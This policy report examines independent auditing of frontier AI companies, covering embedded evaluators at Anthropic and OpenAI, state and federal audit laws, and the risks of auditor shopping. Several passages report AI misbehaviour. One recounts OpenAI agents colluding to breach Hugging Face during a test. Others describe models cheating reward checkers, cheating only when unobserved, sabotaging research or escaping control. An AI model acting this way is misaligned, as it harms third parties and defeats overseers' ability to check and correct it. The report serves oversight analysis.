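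A dispute over OpenAI's treatment of its staff makes the rule more worrying. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest dismissals show the dangers of letting AI companies oversee themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is hardly neutral. The dismissals alone do not prove retaliation, because a company may dismiss people for reasons unrelated to their safety concerns, such as a breach of confidentiality.

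Even if every dismissal was justified, other employees may conclude that talking is risky. At Boeing, delegates who had raised concerns inside the company did not pass them on to the regulator. An evaluator who can interview staff in private is more likely to learn whether fear is keeping them quiet.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR had been working inside Anthropic for about two months when the company announced the embedded programme. That earlier project produced two reports on 5 November and is the best evidence so far of what an evaluator can learn with deep access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that the project was separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

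Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

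They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Much of the evidence came from an index that combines benchmark results into a single score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

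When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the project's terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could publish its general conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

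McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a better reason than embarrassment, but readers cannot tell whether it justifies every redaction. Anthropic also had money at stake, because it was preparing that month to sell shares to the public.

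The narrower redaction categories for embedded evaluators might help in future, but the methods that make Anthropic's research faster would probably still count as trade secrets under them.

METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

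METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public report's "less than two" could also be accurate, but it gives readers quite a different impression. Outsiders who had only the public report could not have noticed the difference.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement is mild, but it concerns the threshold at which Anthropic's own policy calls for more caution.

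METR had also reviewed the previous risk report. METR (2026) published its original review in May alongside an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to change the public report. Publishing both let readers see how METR's assessment changed while Anthropic revised the text. If an auditor published only the final version, readers would not know what the company had negotiated.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

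In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

OpenAI investigated the breach itself and published a technical report. It also invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, another non-profit. The three examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

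METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If all three researchers had spent six eight-hour days only reading them, they would have had about seven seconds for each. So they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that these agents' results often missed key details, were overconfident or were wrong.

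METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so OpenAI was not paying for a favourable opinion. But OpenAI controlled how long the researchers could stay, which limited their work more than a modest fee would have.

The outside evaluators were still useful. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the motive for the next attack. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion alone, but it had an interest in describing the breach as a narrow technical failure. A separate account from outside the company makes the points on which both agree easier to trust.

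The inquiry covered a single incident. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has yet to answer the allegation in court. If the number is even roughly right, outsiders would need a way to choose which incidents to investigate, instead of waiting for the company to invite them to examine one that is already public.

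### The minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had tried to set standards before either company announced its arrangement. They signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The signatories included Joy Buolamwini, who led Gender Shades, as well as Miles Brundage and Stephen Casper. The letter sets five conditions:

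1. Evaluators control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest and have no significant other business with the developer.
2. Developers admit several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Developers can redact only to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
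4. Developers do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

Neither company clearly meets all five conditions. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on variety, since it admitted four organisations at once, while Anthropic has given only METR deep access. Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the condition on access, apart from its restriction on model architecture. Accenture would fail the first condition if it did significant other business with Anthropic, and a large consultancy has many opportunities to do so.

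The time limit on redactions deserves more attention. Valuable secret information about a training method may be common knowledge a year later. If Anthropic had to restore redacted passages after a fixed period, researchers could then check METR's reasoning, and METR would know in advance that they might.

The condition on retaliation is the hardest to meet with a voluntary agreement, because a company that dislikes a report can retaliate without suing anyone, by declining to renew the arrangement and calling this a change of priorities. Several signatories work for organisations that hope to do embedded evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. They know the practical problems, but they would also benefit if companies had to admit more evaluators.

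### Why a finished model is not enough

In a paper listed in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research calls for third-party assessments of training runs, arguing that testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise while a company is training it or using it internally. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows what such an assessment might involve.

In reinforcement learning, software often decides whether a model has completed a task. If a model fools that software, it receives a reward for cheating and becomes more likely to cheat again. A developer might notice and train the model to stop. The model may then have learned to behave honestly or to cheat only when nobody seems to be checking, and it could pass the same final test either way.

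An evaluator who sees only the finished model has to guess whether cheating that appeared during training disappeared or became harder to detect. With training records and saved copies of the model from different stages, the evaluator may be able to tell, and may also see when the cheating began and what the developer did about it.

Internal use raises a similar problem because developers give their own models access to code and computers long before offering them to customers. A model that sabotaged its developer's research could do serious harm without ever going on sale. A test just before release would come too late, and academics who waited for the public version would test it even later.

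Embedding can also make an audit more flexible. If the rules allow it, an evaluator who notices something odd in a transcript can ask the engineer responsible and run another test the same afternoon. AISI can test an unreleased model remotely, but it can't easily use a company's records to follow up on a question. OpenAI's list of approved staff removes part of this advantage.

### Staff, ties and revocable access

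Embedded teams are small compared with the companies they examine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access would also give the six evaluators as many documents to read as an employee has.

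He is right about a full audit of Anthropic, but a small team can do a narrower job properly. Apollo's six people will put in about 24 person-months of work over four months, which is within the range that Stein and colleagues' specialists gave for one expert test of a high-stakes model. METR's eleven-week project at Anthropic took only about six person-months, counted the same way. Readers should therefore treat embedded reports as answers to particular questions, not as assessments of whole companies.

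Personal and professional ties are harder to measure. The evaluators and the companies' safety researchers have similar skills and concerns, and often know one another. Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before joining the embedded programme, and METR has tested models for both companies for years. These relationships build trust and save time, but they can also make evaluators reluctant to accuse people they like, especially those they regard as allies inside a company.

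METR is funded by donations instead of fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This reduces one source of pressure, but METR uses the free access it gets from the companies for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR should be able to show that its research and engineering could continue if a company stopped providing free access.

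METR's conduct is the best evidence against the charge of capture. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold and put the redactions at the top of its report. A thoroughly captured auditor would have done neither. Still, one reasonably tough report does not show how METR would behave if it found something that could stop a product launch.

Anthropic's security rules may make bias harder to catch. The embedded team has to keep its work secret from other METR employees, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents colleagues who have not spent months in Anthropic's offices from checking the team's judgement. METR could ask permission for one or two senior colleagues outside the team to review the team's most important conclusions.

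The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company computers removes much of this risk, so the risk is a poor argument for withholding information from evaluators who work that way.

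The most fundamental objection is that the companies can end the evaluators' access. Both signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessment, but the accord is voluntary. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked its programme to this accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible.

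A company that expelled METR after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide, which gives evaluators some protection. They have less protection against a company that quietly narrows the next project. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is an easy way to make such restrictions visible, and every embedded evaluator could do the same.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" imply more than the science can yet support. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

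She favours publishing the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Embedding evaluators can work against this if they see more and more while the public gets only their conclusions. Readers can rely on a financial auditor's opinion partly because the profession has agreed on what auditors must check. METR and Apollo are still working out what to check, so they need outside criticism more than financial auditors do.

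Some evidence is too dangerous or valuable to publish, but a public body could still receive the unredacted reports and have its own specialists check them. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office in some cases. Review by a public body would not replace public debate, but it would let someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator see the evidence.

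## Private auditors under public supervision in the United States

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that leave AI audits to private auditors under some public supervision. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will designate and register auditors but won't require any developer to hire one. In both states the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and neither state's audit rules provide for routine inspections of the auditors' work. The lack of routine inspections is a serious gap, because experience with financial auditing suggests that inspections make company-paid auditors stricter.

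### Illinois's compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, in early July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages its own internal use of models. From 1 January 2028, each company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these duties.

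The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify with the help of subcontractors. No public body has to approve the choice. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer tax advice has one. The audit rules also do not limit how many years an auditor can serve or require a waiting period before its staff can take jobs with the developer.

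This is mainly a governance audit. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls, but does not have to test a model. If a company sets a very high threshold for danger and follows its own policy, the auditor could report full compliance even if no one outside the company has checked whether the threshold makes sense.

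The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. In return, the company can require the auditor to work on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are reasonable for material about weapons or network security, but they would be much harder to justify for the minutes of a meeting about a release date.

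Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask to see the report, but the company's redactions still apply. Illinois will therefore rely on private auditors whose full findings it has no clear right to read, although the Attorney General might obtain them in a lawsuit. The company must describe and justify its redactions and keep the full report for at least five years.

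Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the law covers and 0.006 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Most of these companies will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

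### California's designated and registered auditors

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what they must show and when it can suspend them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies, universities and non-profits can all apply.

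An applicant must describe its tests, methods and qualifications. The agency must consider whether the applicant has the right staff, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the auditee's control. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. A university laboratory could therefore become an IVO and still be selected by the company it assesses in every audit.

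The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. Earlier drafts gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. In one, a certificate would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or damage caused by its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

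Legislators were probably right to drop the liability shield, since a lenient certificate could have left injured people without compensation. But a developer now gains little from the scheme beyond reputation and some help in court. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the source of the bill. The bill is now much weaker than its early drafts.

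The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about who can work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can design a weapon might well fall outside this definition.

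AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules of the three laws:

- Auditors cannot have a relationship with the auditee that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They cannot audit systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- Nobody can work on an audit of a company where they had material responsibility for its subject in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody can look for or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit.

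An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining an organization for a year after auditing it. The enacted version lets them apply for a job there the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy the conflict-of-interest rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards are demanding, but accountants wrote them with financial statements in mind. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against licensed accountants.

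The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The public register will show who the auditors are and what methods they claim to use, but not what they found. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Outsiders who never see a report can rarely tell that it was bad, so most useful complaints will have to come from the staff of the auditor or the auditee. The law protects auditors' employees who complain.

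One of its rules requires each report to list anything within the report's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor can still decline to judge a difficult question, but must disclose this. The same rule could have improved the platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would give auditors a stronger position. It was still with two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

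The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of duty. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to retain a federally licensed IVO for ongoing assessment.

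The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and a new finding could justify renewal. AISI has no comparable process for delaying a release because of a test result.

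The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license the IVOs and collect information about their funding. The Under Secretary would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved to lack acceptable protection. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This rule is clever because it gives the auditor a financial reason to report problems in writing.

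The standard IVOs would apply is less satisfactory. The bill treats protection as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is a political question whether cheaper medical research is worth a small chance of a disaster. Two honest IVOs could answer that question differently without either making a technical mistake, and a developer would have a clear reason to hire the more optimistic one.

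| Law | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who may audit | What gets published | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, every year | Competent third parties, without a licence | Summary and redacted report | 2028 |
| SB 813, California | No | IVOs that the state designates | The state's criteria, but no audit findings | Criteria due by 2028 |
| AB 1405, California | No | Registered auditors | Register of auditors, no findings | 2029 |
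| FRONTIER Act, federal bill | Yes, every year; the largest also need an IVO | Competent third parties; licensed IVOs | Redacted compliance report | Not law |

If Congress passed the bill, states could no longer impose their own audit duties on frontier developers. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of the bill's targets, so the bill could override that law before the first compulsory audit takes place.

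The White House accord of 29 September 2026 imposes no legal duty. Judging by OpenAI's embedded programme, a company can keep its promise to work with an outside auditor by working with evaluators it picks itself, largely on its own terms.

### The case for competing private auditors

The idea behind the IVOs goes back to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients describes a system in which the government sets the objectives and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way of meeting them.

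For example, the government might set a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen. One licensed regulator might test this with laboratory studies and another with automated questions and expert review. Each developer would sign up with one regulator and follow its rules. A regulator would win clients if it found a cheaper way to get an equally sound result, but the government would revoke its licence if it kept missing the target. Officials would need to know what result they wanted but not how to design every test, and the tests could change without a new law.

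Clark's employer, Anthropic, would be one of the regulated companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. The argument may still be right, because frontier models change faster than most legislation and even AISI has struggled to keep its tests difficult enough.

Policy Gradients also predicts that the FRONTIER Act would attract good people to auditing, including former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from the world's AI safety institutes. Hiring institute staff would have a drawback, because governments need the same specialists to supervise private auditors.

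Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a profession. Their auditors would check a company's claims, and its practices, against shared standards. To show how far readers can rely on a result, they propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor does or could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly assesses particular systems | The best of existing practice; proposed as the baseline |
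| 2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A clean report at the first level rests on the assumption that the company was largely honest with its auditor. Brundage and colleagues think that is acceptable as a start. The labels would at least prevent a company from presenting a three-week remote test as a thorough investigation. The researchers also want an audit finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, such as after a major change to the model. Illinois's yearly report has no such expiry condition.

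Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation. They would also require waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. California adopted a waiting period in one direction only, and Illinois adopted neither measure.

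Contributors to the proposal include one person from Fathom and staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. The last four organizations could gain work from the proposal. Not every contributor endorsed every claim. Despite the potential conflicts of interest, the proposal acknowledges the dangers of company-paid auditing more than the state laws do, by calling for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

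### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks a market of IVOs would repeat one of the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares IVOs with credit-rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the crisis, banks combined loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an analyst did not think a package deserved the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. As a result, the top rating stopped being a reliable sign that a package was safe.

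The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would. Scholl argues that they behaved quite rationally, because a strict agency would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for lenient ones came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten their survival. Accounting firms sometimes receive light penalties too. Scholl cites a $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Clients did desert Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Frontier AI would start with even fewer auditors, so a regulator might be just as reluctant to withdraw a licence.

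Customers may not push for strict audits. Someone buying a building wants it to survive a fire, so they benefit from strict inspection. But Scholl points out that some AI customers may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

Policy Gradients comes closest to an answer when it argues that each IVO would acquire a track record. Reputation works well if failures are common enough to count. Suppose a lenient IVO and a strict one each have ten clients, and each client's yearly chance of a disaster is 2 per cent under the lenient IVO and 0.5 per cent under the strict one. If the disasters are independent, the lenient IVO still has an 82 per cent chance of a year without one, and the strict IVO has a 95 per cent chance. It could take many years for their records to show which is better, and by then the lenient IVO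 may have taken the strict one's clients.

The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because the Under Secretary could revoke an auditor's licence before any disaster, on finding that models the auditor had verified lacked acceptable protection. But the government would first have to discover the problem, probably by testing the models again. A country that uses private auditors because it has too few public testers would then need those testers to supervise the auditors.

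Scholl also considers random assignment, which reformers discussed for credit ratings. He objects that it removes the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve their methods. In Gujarat, however, random assignment came with higher pay for the most accurate auditors. Auditors assigned at random can still compete for a place on the list, a bonus or a larger share of the work, as long as a public body judges who did well. As with the rechecks, the main difficulty for AI is measuring accuracy.

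### What a choice of auditors does to the odds

Even competent auditors make mistakes, and a company that can try several of them is more likely to get an unsafe model passed. Suppose there are five auditors, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing an unsafe model. If a public body assigns one of them, the model passes 10 per cent of the time. If the company can try all five and show the public only a pass, the model passes unless all five refuse it. The probability that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the model passes about 41 per cent of the time.

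The damage in this example comes from the company's power to choose its auditor and to stay silent about refusals, though nobody is corrupt or even lenient. That power also makes a pass much less informative, as the table shows for auditors who would each pass a safe model 90 per cent of the time.

| | One assigned auditor | Up to five, with refusals kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model gets a pass | 10% | 41% |
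| Safe model gets a pass | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| How much likelier a pass is for a safe model | 9 times | 2.4 times |

The cost would not prevent this, since five audits of the lightest grade would total $1.5 million to $3 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Time might be more of an obstacle. Five three-week audits in a row would take about three and a half months, though a company could run several at once.

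In practice, auditors' mistakes are partly correlated, because they read the same research and use similar tests. If all five always reached the same verdict, the figure would stay at 10 per cent however many the company tried. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25 per cent. Correlation therefore reduces what a company can gain by shopping for a favourable verdict, but it also makes honest second opinions less useful, since auditors will tend to miss the same dangers. A regulator should not encourage auditors to copy each other's methods just to discourage shopping.

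Differences in strictness between auditors are more troublesome. If four auditors each pass an unsafe model 5 per cent of the time and a fifth does so 30 per cent of the time, the average is still 10 per cent, and a company that tries all five has a 43 per cent chance of a pass, much as before. But a company that knows which auditor is lenient can go there first and have a 30 per cent chance of passing with no refusals to hide.

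A duty to disclose every engagement would work well against the first kind of shopping. If the public learned that four auditors had failed a model before a fifth passed it, the pass would not reassure anyone. With the error rates in the table, that sequence is 729 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Few companies would try a third auditor if they had to publish the first two results.

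The duty would have to begin when an auditor first gets access, or even when it first discusses its methods with the company. Otherwise a company could end the work as soon as it went badly. Illinois requires developers to publish the audit reports they receive, but its audit rules don't mention engagements that end before a report exists. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their records for ten years but doesn't require them to tell the state when a company dismisses them. The FRONTIER Act's funding reports might at least let officials see who paid whom.

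Disclosure is much less effective against a company that goes directly to a lenient auditor. A regulator could compare auditors' pass rates, but a high rate might only mean that an auditor has careful clients. Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, leaving the smaller problem that some companies would get one by chance. To identify lenient auditors, someone has to examine how auditors reached their conclusions.

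### Inspecting the auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Until then, accounting firms had largely reviewed one another. The board's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the system is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

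The evidence suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect some of these auditors, but not those in countries, such as China, that did not let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

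*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) studied the effect of inspecting auditors by comparing companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit announcements after its auditor came under inspection, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable.

These studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality, because nobody knows the true state of every company's accounts. Countries that kept inspectors out may also differ in other ways from those that let them in. But the studies agree with each other and with the results in Gujarat, where private auditors reported more honestly under a scheme that included rechecks. The studies are better evidence for inspection than any available for licensing AI auditors based on an application.

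In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after it had obtained stolen information about which audits the board would inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired were involved in the leak. An inspector of AI auditors would recruit from an even smaller group of specialists, so it would need waiting periods before job changes for its own staff as well as for the auditors.

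The PCAOB's inspectors can also judge an audit against detailed accounting and auditing standards. An inspector of AI audits could check that an auditor ran the tests it claimed to have run, used the right version of the model and followed up on odd results. The inspector would find it harder to judge whether the auditor was right to call a risk acceptable.

An inspector needs a record of the auditor's work to do even the simpler checks. California already requires registered auditors to keep documentation for ten years, so a future inspector there would have records to review. In Illinois, a developer can stop its auditor from copying material or taking it off the premises, so the evidence behind a report may never leave the developer's offices.

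## Which audit steps most need an independent party

Few people have both the skills to audit frontier AI and no ties to the companies that develop it, so a regulator has to decide which parts of an audit need those people most. The candidates are the three steps of developing, collecting and judging, and the decisions about what to publish and who checks the auditor. A company can distort each in a different way, and some distortions are much easier to discover afterwards than others.

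Researchers disagree about which audit steps most need an independent party. Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or experts appointed by those bodies, to collect and judge the evidence in the most critical audits. They worry less about who develops the tests, and expect every kind of auditor to help develop them.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research distinguishes producing facts from analysing them. Buck suggests that outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts that matter. The company would report the rest, and independent analysts would assess how much danger the facts indicate.

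Another possible answer is that independent people should design the tests, because the choice of test can determine the result before anyone runs it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin report by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, looks at this step most closely. It adapts the framework of Stein and colleagues and shares three authors with that work, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent research groups.

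### Designing the test

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop a test: a public body does it alone, a public body works with contractors, outsiders do it on their own with a grant, or the AI company does it. Their nine criteria for choosing between these include the expertise and model access the work requires, cost, urgency, the sensitivity of the information and the designers' incentives to prevent harm.

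They suggest asking, when a capable designer has a conflict of interest, whether a public body could detect a test that did not work and how long that would take. These are good questions to ask about every audit step. Independence matters most where nobody else would notice an error before the model's release.

Studies of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology show how much the choice of test matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices, who had eight weeks in a laboratory to complete safe tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

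*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it at solving biology problems on a computer. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to AISI.

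Hong's and Zhang's teams used several of the same models, so better technology does not explain why their results differ. Both results can be right, since answering questions and doing laboratory work are different skills. But a company that wanted to play down the danger could choose the laboratory trial, and a campaign group that wanted tighter rules could choose the computer test, without either falsifying anything.

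Companies also design their own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Because the results are private, the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, but outsiders cannot check whether they were a fair sample.

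A company can let outsiders improve its tests and still control what counts as passing. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR (2025) explains that an earlier model, o3, had beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance but did not share them, so METR could not know what score on ProtocolQA would have mattered.

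Independent parties need little access to design a test. Stein and colleagues think that similar models and sample data may be enough, and designers can often work on models that are already public. Design can take a long time (AISI spent five months on one simulated network), but most of the work can be done before the new model exists.

An independent auditor can still design a poor test. NIST, a public agency, had no stake in face recognition companies' success and still overlooked racial differences in accuracy for years. Paying two or three groups to design tests separately would reduce the risk of missing such problems more than choosing one group with perfect credentials.

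### Producing and analysing the facts

The strongest evidence on collecting the facts comes from Gujarat, where auditors hired by the plants often falsely reported compliance. This seems a strong reason not to let AI companies produce most of the facts. But the reform that made auditors more honest assigned them at random, paid them centrally and had engineering colleges recheck a sample of their readings, without requiring officials to take every reading.

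There is also a practical reason for companies to produce the facts. Frontier developers have far more records than a small outside team can read, as METR found when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Buck adds that the two jobs need different skills. For example, the people who try to break into a developer's servers do not need to work for the organisation that writes the overall risk assessment.

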